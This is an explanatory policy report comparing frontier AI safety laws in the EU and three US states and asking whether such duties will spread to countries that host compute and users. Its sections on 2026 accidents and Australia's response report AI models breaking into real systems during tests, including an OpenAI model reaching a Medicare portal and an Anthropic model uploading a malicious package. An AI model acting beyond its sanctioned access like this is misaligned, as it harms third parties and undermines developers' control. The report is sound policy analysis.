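# Will frontier AI safety duties spread to the countries that host compute and deployment?

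## Frontier AI duties, host countries and how rules cross borders

Frontier AI safety duties are legal obligations on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such duties since 2024. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, but their models run in data centres in many other countries and are used in almost every country. A company might train a model in Texas, keep a copy in Malaysia to serve customers across Southeast Asia, and answer for the model's safety only to regulators in Brussels and Sacramento.

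It is unclear whether frontier AI safety duties will reach the countries that house the data centres and the users. This matters because a developer fixes a model's capabilities in training and every product built on the model inherits them, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They give the example of sexual imagery of children. Training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, and a model that can produce it in one country can produce it in any other. A government with no power to license or tax the developer has to rely on foreign law, write its own, or go without.

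The EU and the three American states are source jurisdictions, meaning that their law already imposes some of the duties. A host country has no frontier developer of its own, but companies train, run or widely use frontier models there. It is a compute host if it houses the data centres and a deployment host if its people and firms widely use the models. Many countries are both.

### The six duties

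The four source laws differ in wording, but their main demands on frontier developers come down to six duties:

- Publish a safety framework, a document in which the developer explains how it identifies severe risks from its models and what it does about them.
- Assess catastrophic risk, by working out how a particular model could contribute to harm on a very large scale.
- Test the model, including adversarial tests in which evaluators try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
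- Report serious incidents to a regulator within a deadline.
- Secure the model weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Anyone who copies them can run the model.
- Accept an independent audit, in which an outside body checks whether the developer has met its obligations.

The table compares these with the four laws. The EU column combines Article 55 of the AI Act with the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk". General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and other products build on them.

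| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Framework goes to the regulator; public summary where needed | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Assess catastrophic risk | Yes, directly | Through the framework | Through the framework | Through the framework |
| Test the model | Yes, directly | Through the framework | Through the framework | Through the framework |
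| Report serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Secure the weights | Yes, directly | Through the framework | Through the framework | Through the framework |
| Independent audit | No; the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | No | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
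| Largest main penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a duty. In the EU, crossing it creates a presumption that the developer can try to rebut. In the three states, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, but only a "large" frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, has to publish a framework. The main penalties also apply only to large developers. A smaller company that crosses the compute threshold must still report incidents, but the penalty section of Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) sets no fine for failing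 to do so, and neither do the New York and Illinois texts.

Much of the American approach relies on frameworks that developers write themselves. The statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) does not require a particular test or level of security. A large developer must instead publish how it judges whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it protects unreleased weights, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. Article 55 of the EU AI Act is more direct, obliging the developer to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty to protect infrastructure matters to compute hosts because the infrastructure of a model sold in Europe may well be outside Europe.

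All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition does not require the harm or the storage to occur in the United States.

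Under all three state laws, developers must report the theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied the weights from a foreign data centre but had not yet hurt anybody, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground. The EU's Code, by contrast, asks for a report within five days when weights leak.

Illinois alone requires an audit, a duty with "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer publishes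 a redacted report within 30 days. The audit tests compliance with the framework section of the Act, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework would pass.

### How firm the source laws are

The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission alone enforces these duties, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine its developer. The Commission also plans its own capacity to evaluate advanced models for cybersecurity risks, which should begin operating in 2027, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' newsletter *AI View* (2026).

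The EU amended the Act a few days before those powers began. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, which cover uses such as hiring and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. The dates for frontier models, which are covered in a separate chapter, did not change.

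The Omnibus lowered the standing of the Code of Practice. Under the original Act, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would have given the code general validity across the Union. The Omnibus removed that power on the reasoning that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity, so a company that follows one is not automatically presumed to have obeyed the law. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result, and a developer may still rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance. The European rules are therefore awkward for a foreign legislator to copy, because Article 55 consists of four short obligations, and the details that make them usable, such as the deadlines for incident reports, are in a document that lacks the force of law even in Europe.

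In the United States, California's law came first, and New York and Illinois wrote theirs to match. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how a later bill rewrote the act to follow California's law. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the same law firm says the three states have set a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models both in those states and in the rest of the country.

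The federal government is the main threat to these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal framework to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and all three laws were still standing in early December 2026. Some federal proposals would build on the state approach. Two legislators, one from each party, have circulated a draft "Great American AI Act". According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), it would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large frontier developers.

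California and New York let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Under the Illinois bill, compliance with an equivalent federal regime would satisfy the whole Act, but only if that regime includes a comparable independent audit. A federal reporting rule without such an audit could therefore replace the California and New York reports but leave the Illinois duties in place, unless Congress expressly overrode them.

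### Legal hooks

A legal hook is the fact that brings a company under a law. Lawmakers can use four: the company sells in their market, develops or runs the model in their territory, is based there, or acts elsewhere in ways that have effects there.

The EU ties the reach of its AI Act to its market. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". The place of training doesn't matter, so a model that a Saudi or American company trains in the Gulf comes under Article 55 when the company offers it in Europe. For AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the underlying models, the Act also covers foreign providers when people use their system's output in the Union, which is close to jurisdiction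 based on effects.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bases its reach on both market and territory, covering frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Illinois uses almost the same words when it forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement. The definitions and duties in California's SB 53 don't mention location. They depend on how much computation a company has used and how much it earns, so the law's reach is set by general limits on state power. In practice the question of reach seldom arises, since several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California and all of them sell there.

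The word "operating" in New York's clause matters for compute hosts. If Malaysia or the UAE copied the clause, a frontier model running in one of its data centres would fall under that country's law even if every user was abroad. Malaysia began consulting in July 2026 on a bill that covers systems marketed, developed or used in the country, wherever they are physically located, so hosting a system for foreign users does not by itself appear to be enough to bring it under the bill.

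Jurisdictional hooks determine who owes a duty, but not who receives the information it produces. Host countries get only some of that information. Anyone in Jakarta can read a safety framework on a company's website, but incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, an office in New York's financial regulator, the Illinois emergency management agency and attorney general, or the European Commission's AI Office. California and Illinois let officials share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but do not list foreign governments. New York's office may share them with "other governmental entities" at its discretion. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests, so a host government could not obtain one that way even if the model had harmed its citizens.

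Inspection powers are also limited by territory. When AI Office officials investigate certain AI products, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the Omnibus lets them enter business premises only if those premises are "located in the Union".

### Who the host countries are

The most important host countries for this question are Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Vietnam, Thailand, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Japan, Australia and Brazil. Schwab and colleagues use California's definition, under which a country hosts no frontier developer if no company headquartered there had trained a model above the state's training compute threshold by 30 July 2026. South Korea and Japan are borderline cases because their companies train sizeable models of their own. Published estimates put the training compute of Mistral AI in France and Cohere in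 Canada below the threshold.

The scale of data centre building varies widely. The UAE and the United States announced plans in May 2025 for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Singapore, where land and power are scarce, put its entire data centre capacity at a little over 1.4 gigawatts in 2024. Google said in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, and Amazon promised to invest A$20 billion in Australia from 2025 to 2029. In 2024 Microsoft pledged $2.2 billion to Malaysia and $1.7 billion to Indonesia, each over four years. These commitments cover different periods and come from companies and governments that gain from announcing large numbers, and some of the money will arrive late or not at all. They are still good enough to distinguish the Gulf states, which have small populations and mainly host compute, from India,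 Indonesia and Brazil, whose very large numbers of users give them some weight as markets whether or not the servers are local.

How much weight a host country without a frontier developer carries is disputed. By Schwab and colleagues' measure, the EU has no frontier developer either, and they treat it like the others in their sample of twenty jurisdictions. Yet it has imposed binding duties on foreign companies, because those companies want its customers. Other hosts without a frontier developer therefore have a precedent, but they lack a market as large and rich as Europe's and a comparable regulator.

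Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found none outside the EU that placed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses, and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these subjects, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. These results show a low starting point for any forecast, though the sample leaves out the United States and China, and the study counts provisions on paper without measuring how well they work.

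### How rules spread

Political scientists call the spread of a rule from one jurisdiction to others diffusion, and they usually distinguish four mechanisms. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden call these coercion, economic competition, learning and imitation. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), they found evidence of all four in the spread of antismoking rules among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. Between countries, coercion often works through trade terms or market access, so "pressure" is a better word for it.

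Under pressure, a government adopts a rule because a stronger government would make it worse off for refusing. American licences for advanced chips can create this pressure when they set security conditions for the data centre that receives the chips.

Governments competing for the same investment consider each other's rules when setting their own. If Thailand kept its law light to win a data centre, Malaysia would have a reason to do the same. Competition can also raise standards where customers prefer a well-regulated location.

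Learning means that officials look at how a rule has worked or might work before they decide. Virginia is taking this approach to audits. DLA Piper reports that a recent state law directs officials to evaluate the feasibility and impact of independent verification organisations before the state commits itself.

Imitation is copying a policy without that inquiry, because the model is respected or readily available. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it. New York and Illinois adopted its exact figures: 10²⁶ operations, $500 million in revenue, 50 people and $1 billion. They can hardly have been learning from results, because California's first annual summary of incident reports is not due before January 2027, months after both legislatures acted. A wish to spare companies three different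 rulebooks would explain the copying equally well, and that motive is closer to competition. Imitation was the shortest-lived of the four mechanisms in Shipan and Volden's data, so a host country motivated by prestige might copy a frontier law early or not at all.

The Brussels Effect is the best-known account of how EU rules spread abroad. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term in 2012. In its de facto form, companies apply an EU rule everywhere because one way of working is cheaper than several. Microsoft did this in 2018 when it extended the main rights in the EU's data protection regulation to consumers worldwide. In the de jure form, other states write the EU rule into their own law, as Brazil did the same year with a data protection statute modelled on the European one. A state can also rely on EU rules without copying them. A bill before the Illinois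 General Assembly would treat a developer as meeting one of its requirements if the developer had a comparable safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU AI Act.

The de facto form depends on what Bradford calls non-divisibility, meaning that a company finds it impractical or too costly to run different versions for different markets. Schwab and colleagues set out two opposing positions on whether this holds for AI. Christoph (2026) argues that AI compliance divides easily, because the trained model stays the same everywhere and a company can supply full documentation in Europe and very little elsewhere. He makes an exception for frontier models, where the required safety measures may eventually change the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code already operate on the model itself, so a signatory would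 find it costly to customise its models by market, and the Code becomes its global baseline.

The six duties differ in how readily their effects cross borders. When a developer tests a model and trains out a dangerous capability, every country that uses that version benefits. A published framework is also available everywhere. An incident report, however, goes to one regulator, and a company can easily report to officials in California without informing anyone in Malaysia. Weight security lies in between, because a company may keep copies of the same weights in several data centres and has to guard each of them.

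## The case that the duties will spread

Those who expect frontier safety duties to reach host countries argue that a developer that must satisfy the EU will find it cheaper to behave the same way everywhere, so other countries will benefit without legislating. They also argue that AI accidents alarm governments, which then pass rules they would otherwise have put off.

### Bradford's conditions

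Bradford's theory has five conditions. The jurisdiction needs a large market, regulators able to enforce its rules, and rules stricter than those elsewhere. What it regulates must be "inelastic", meaning that a company cannot avoid the rules by moving. The company's conduct must also be "non-divisible", meaning that it is impractical to follow different rules in different markets. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation*, a post in the Network Law Review, applies the theory to the AI Act and predicts that the EU's influence will be limited.

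The market conditions hold fairly well for frontier models. The EU has about 450 million residents, and a developer can move its headquarters but not its European customers. Developers can still withhold products from those customers for a while. In July 2024, for example, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment.

Enforcement is harder to judge. The Commission can now inspect models, fine developers, and order them to reduce a risk or recall a model, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. It has held these powers for only four months. Schwab and colleagues set out the argument of one critic, Anton Leicht, who thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. In his view, rules with foreign reach worked when they drew little attention, and the US government now treats control over its AI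 industry as a strategic imperative.

The EU's rules are not always the strictest. New York's deadline for incident reports is shorter than some of the Code's, and only Illinois requires an audit. If companies adopt those two duties worldwide, the pressure will have to come from American states.

The best-known application of the theory to AI, Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is now mainly of historical interest. It was written while the AI Act was still a draft, and it argued that a de facto effect was especially likely among large American technology companies with "high-risk" systems. The Omnibus postponed the rules on those systems, so the prediction remains untested. The Commission's original draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, but the rules for those models took effect first. The paper also suggested that the EU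 might supply the "first and most influential operationalisation" of trustworthy AI. That describes the Code of Practice quite well, since it was the first detailed official account of what a frontier developer should do. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* predicted that the Act would affect other countries but have only a limited Brussels Effect.

Supporters of the Code hope it will become a reference text. Siméon Campos, who founded the risk management organisation SaferAI, gave a talk on the Code subtitled "Towards a Global Standard for Frontier AI Risk Management". Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, said the Code had largely improved on SaferAI's own framework. He also said SaferAI had co-written the risk framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 published its framework in early 2025, before the Code was final, so it cannot be an example of the Code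 spreading. But it suggests that standards could also reach the Gulf through specialists who advise companies and governments in several countries.

The term "Brussels Effect" sometimes means only that an EU law applies outside the EU, the first of four meanings that Greenleaf separates in *EU AI Act*. That alone does not spread the duties to other countries. When Article 55 binds a Californian developer because it sells in Germany, nothing has yet changed for a user in Vietnam. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, concludes that the Act's influence abroad looks more like "experimentalist governance", in which jurisdictions pursue broad common goals, try different rules and revise them by comparing results. If he is right, host countries will adopt the parts of the Act that suit them, and market pressure won't determine which parts.

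### Whether compliance divides by country

Iradukunda argued for non-divisibility on the blog of the ILINA Program, an African AI safety research group, with poorer countries in mind. To apply the Code's model-level measures only in Europe, a developer would have to train, test and maintain a separate version for everyone else. A user in Nairobi therefore gets a model that meets the European standard even if Kenya has passed no law of its own.

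The argument covers only companies that sign the Code. The first signatories, announced in the summer of 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Developers that refuse must still comply with the Act. As Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out, they can show compliance in some other way, which makes it harder for outsiders to know what they have done.

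Christoph replies that companies complied with the EU's data protection regulation by rebuilding the systems that collect, process and store personal data, which left them no economic reason to run a weaker system in parallel. With AI, however, the expensive part is the model, which the developer has already paid for, and preparing a thinner set of documents for other markets costs little. Christoph allows that frontier models could be an exception, but only if the EU specifies its requirements early enough to influence how developers work.

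The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different duties.

Iradukunda's argument applies best to testing. Once a developer has trained a dangerous behaviour out of a model, keeping a second, more dangerous version for Brazil would cost money and bring no obvious return. But some protections are separate from the model's weights, such as the filters developers commonly use to screen questions and answers, and a company could apply these in one country but not in another. It could also test a model thoroughly in English but hardly at all in Thai or Malay, and the results would then be little evidence of how well its safeguards work in those languages.

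Assessing catastrophic risk is similar, in that the analysis concerns the model and the developer needs to do it only once. However, the developer can easily give the written assessment to some governments and not others. A ministry in Jakarta that lacks the Commission's power to demand the assessment can only request it.

Malaysia can read a framework published under California's law but cannot enforce it. Under the European rules, it may see only a summary.

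The Illinois audit would be hard to confine to Illinois, because the framework it checks covers the company's frontier models wherever customers use them. Foreign governments will be able to read the redacted report but will have no right to the evidence behind it.

A developer could spend less on guards, access controls and monitoring at data centres in some countries, but a thief who copies a model's weights from the worst-protected site can do as much harm with them as one who copies them from the best. This gives developers a reason of their own to apply one security standard everywhere, or to keep their strongest models out of places they cannot secure.

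Incident reporting is completely divisible, since a developer need not tell any government that cannot punish its silence.

So a host country that relies on foreign law can expect a safer model, but it will not get the reports or the power to act when the safety measures fail. The law may also contribute less to the model's safety than Iradukunda's argument implies. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, before any government required one, and the Code is partly a record of what the leading developers were already doing. It should have the most effect on companies that would otherwise do less, and on all developers if competition tempts them to cut corners.

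The market route has another gap, which became important in 2026. Developers run their newest models internally for some time before selling them, and European rules protect a host country much less from a model that is not on sale in Europe.

### Accidents in 2026

Over the summer of 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real systems belonging to other organisations. On 21 July OpenAI published an account of a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a model evaluation. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth by 9 September. Anthropic's developers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity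 incidents* (September 2026) found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but had not tried to hide what they did. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had got into three companies. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded nineteen events across ten of its own evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

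More incidents do not automatically lead to more law. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, yet none of the host countries that Schwab and colleagues studied had followed the EU in obliging developers to evaluate their models. The break-ins are more likely to prompt a host government to act because the victim could be in a country with no connection to the developer, and its government might learn of the breach only if the developer chose to disclose it. Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House, whose work Schwab and colleagues summarise, argue that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. The break-ins crossed borders but fell well short of a crisis.

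They also exposed a weakness in the laws that host countries might copy. California treats a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer, but only when the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Gomez and colleagues, cited in the same paper, compared California's law with the EU Act and found that neither requires reports of near misses. A government with an exact copy of California's law would probably not have received reports of most of the break-ins.

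A Malaysian minister responded publicly to reports of this kind, and by mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain models during tests. Australia went further and announced a plan for new legislation.

### Australia's proposal

In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a government website that provides data on Australia's public health insurance. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet set up a rapid review, whose *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, describe a "non-public" model carrying out "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task". Unlike Anthropic's models, it had not been told to practise hacking. OpenAI has said the incident was unintentional.

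Kim Dong-won's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026), an article for ZDNet Korea, reports that the government judged the disclosure of information at the time inadequate. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra as well as at the company. By late September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was calling for global safeguards, according to *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026).

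On 10 November Albanese announced that Australia would legislate safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in the country and create a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). The plan also includes risk assessments and continuing disclosure of a safety and security framework (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, 2026). It therefore includes a version of nearly all six frontier duties. The clearest difference is that the independent evaluation would examine the model itself, which the Illinois audit does not.

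Australia's safety duties are still a proposal. No bill is before parliament, and the November announcement gave no date for one, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The government has not yet settled the exact criteria for which companies the duties will cover. In July, it expected to introduce legislation on its broader AI Standards in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

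The rapid review is weaker than the prime minister's announcement. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but the third asks it only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). That reporting would include misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by AI agents, a wider range of events than California's law covers. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no reporting duty by itself.

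The accidents most likely added frontier duties to a law the government already meant to write. White presents the plan as the government's response to the Medicare breach, but Albanese had announced the AI Standards in July, when the main subjects were data centres, jobs and sovereignty. The government then consulted on AI training and large data centres in PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026). By 18 September, six days before it released the review's terms, the proposed national rules already included the reporting of "rogue AI" incidents. *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026), from a journalist's newsletter, called the frontier safety provisions a pleasant surprise because experts had been asking for them with little response. Officials may have known about the Medicare breach by then, and they could have read OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts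 from July. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) also puts the announcement in the context of global unease after a string of hacking incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

Australia is only one case, and a favourable one. It had an AI Safety Institute, a cyber intelligence agency that could join the review, and a bill in preparation. Its government says the standards will build trust and attract investment, so it does not see strictness as a disadvantage in the competition for data centres. A host without those advantages might respond to a similar breach by extending its existing cybersecurity rules and place no duty on the developer. Schwab and colleagues found that pattern in the jurisdictions they studied, where incident reporting mostly runs through channels that governments set up for other purposes.

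## The case that laws will spread without the frontier duties

A country can pass an AI law without regulating frontier developers, and some expect most host countries to do this. They think legislators will borrow the EU's vocabulary and subjects but place the duties on companies that use AI, online platforms and their own ministries. The result would be a stripped-out law, one that follows a foreign model but leaves out the duties on frontier developers.

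AI laws could spread without the frontier duties even if market pressure works as Bradford describes, because a government that believes the EU has already made the models safer has less reason to put political effort into regulating the developers itself.

The best evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who went through the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and the EU, section by section. They recorded what each section requires, of whom, and with what legal force, so their data can show whether a duty applies to the company that built the model. Most comparisons of AI policy only list which documents a country has.

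### How the mapping works

The researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They counted only texts that governments had adopted or published by 30 July, and did not accept news reports or summaries as sources. They found 101 documents that deal with general-purpose AI or with risks particular to it. The language model Claude located and coded most of the provisions, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

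They sorted the provisions into four governance areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. An assessment counts only if it concerns risks to a whole sector or society. Evaluation includes tests, audits and certification, and prohibitions include any arrangements for detecting breaches. Incident reporting covers only grave harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so duties to report near misses do not count.

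These areas cover four of the six frontier duties, because audits fall under evaluation. The mapping has no separate category for publishing a safety framework or securing model weights, so it provides little evidence of how far those two duties have spread.

The most useful part of the method is how it records absence. When a researcher completed the search for a country and found nothing in one of the four areas, the team recorded a "confirmed absence". If the search was incomplete, they marked the coverage as uncertain and investigated further. An ordinary policy tracker leaves a blank in both cases. Experts on each jurisdiction then reviewed the results, in interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and in writing for the rest. The final dataset contains 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. A better search could still overturn an absence, especially in Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean,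 where the team relied on machine-assisted translation.

### Rules that stop short of the developer

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

Even the 22 percent overstates how far the frontier duties have spread, because much of this binding law does not concern developers. The United Kingdom has twelve binding provisions, all in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act, and none places a duty on providers of general-purpose models. Brazil's binding provisions come from criminal law and rules for its courts and elections. Its general AI bill, which would bind developers, has been before the legislature for more than three years.

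Risk assessment shows the same pattern. Sixteen jurisdictions have at least one provision on it, but 46 percent of the provisions give the task to a public authority, and none of those requires the authority to act before a model's release. Only the EU and South Korea have binding, economy-wide risk assessment duties in force for providers, and the South Korean statute doesn't name any catastrophic danger, such as help with weapons or loss of control. Outside the EU, only a voluntary Singaporean testing framework calls for an assessment of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks before release. Fewer than a quarter of all the risk provisions require anyone to send the result to a named authority.

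The team found only 27 provisions on incident reporting and confirmed that 78 other cases had none. Nine of the provisions address providers, and three of those, all European, are binding and in force. India has the only binding duty outside the EU that falls on a private company, and it applies to online intermediaries such as social media platforms.

Schwab and colleagues find that, outside South Korea, governments have adopted the EU Act's "high-risk" classification, which depends on how people use a system, but none in the sample has adopted its general-purpose model class by name. This is the clearest sign that countries are leaving out the frontier duties. Seventeen jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or a subclass such as generative AI, but fifteen of them do so by describing the technology or listing its outputs, such as text and images, which gives a frontier developer no clear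 test of whether it is covered. Only the EU and South Korea use a compute threshold.

### Testing and the question of South Korea

Governments outside the EU write a great deal about testing. The mapping has 136 provisions on evaluation and verification across sixteen jurisdictions, but only six are in binding law. Two of the six set up evaluation bodies or programmes without requiring any testing. A third has the European Commission's own AI Office assess certain products, and a fourth requires audits of AI that Brazilian courts use.

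The remaining two are Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. The paper contradicts itself on Article 30. According to its abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. But its section on testing counts Article 30 as a binding provision that applies to the entity that built the model, and a later passage describes South Korea as having a binding chain of rules that includes evaluation duties.

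The Korean wording probably explains the disagreement. Article 30 is in a binding statute, but under it companies need only make an effort to have "high-impact" AI verified or certified in advance. The law defines high impact by how the AI is used. The abstract is therefore the better guide on testing. South Korea's firmer duty on developers is to assess and manage risk.

Governments that ask for tests rarely say what counts as passing. Ninety of the 136 provisions rely on self-assessment, while thirty allow or require an independent assessor. One kind of test measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, for example in making a weapon. This test matters a great deal for catastrophic risk, but it appears only in the EU's Code of Practice and a document from the UK's AI Security Institute.

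Draft general AI laws in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would break the pattern by imposing mandatory duties on providers, but none had passed by the cut-off date. Chile's bill has been before the legislature since 2024. An expert the team consulted said the government's revised text was closely modelled on the EU Act, and recalled that academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill.

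These bills are evidence that some host governments are interested in frontier duties. Three of the four countries are in the lower half of the paper's ranking by economic and political weight, and they have drafted the most demanding obligations outside the EU. However, a ministry can easily put strict language in a bill that it does not expect to pass.

### Why the duties land elsewhere

Schwab and colleagues' hypothesized explanation is that governments are using existing regulators, which can give orders only to the firms they already supervise. Of the 144 public bodies named in the documents, almost four in five existed before they took on an AI role, and only nine were dedicated AI regulators.

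A central bank, for example, has authority over the banks it licenses but not over a developer in San Francisco. The Central Bank of the UAE issued guidance in 2026 that asks licensed institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A bank might try to pass that demand on to a model developer in a contract, and a large bank might succeed. But the obligation would still belong to the bank and would cover only the product it buys.

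Borrowed rules also keep their original triggers, such as a suspicious transaction, a data breach or a service outage. If a model behaves dangerously without causing one of these, a country that relies on such rules may have no duty that applies.

The second reason is that governments build the capacity to test before they require testing. Thirty of the 136 testing provisions assign testing to a national authority. Eleven jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or a similar evaluation body, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute is among the most active, yet it has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. In Canada and Japan, the state also runs evaluations by agreement with companies.

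The mapping is a snapshot from July 2026, so it can't settle whether building capacity leads to binding duties or replaces them. Australia is some evidence that it leads to them. It had a safety institute without enforcement powers when the mapping closed, then announced plans in November for binding duties and a regulator. In Canada, by contrast, an expert told the team not to expect a general AI law, because the government's priority is commercialising the technology.

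A different reading is that these governments have done what suits them. A state without a frontier developer can do little about how companies train models but a lot about how its own banks, hospitals and ministries use them. The paper treats the focus on use as a possible design choice rather than a failure. Both this reading and the one about older regulators imply that the next host country to legislate will begin with deployers.

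Companies may also treat non-binding guidance as mandatory. A Japanese expert explained that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and expert review of the UAE found that banks treat the Central Bank's guidance as binding because they could lose their licences if they ignored it. The 22 percent figure therefore understates the pressure on firms that need a local regulator's goodwill, though probably not by much for frontier developers, since few of them hold licences in these countries.

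### What the sample leaves out

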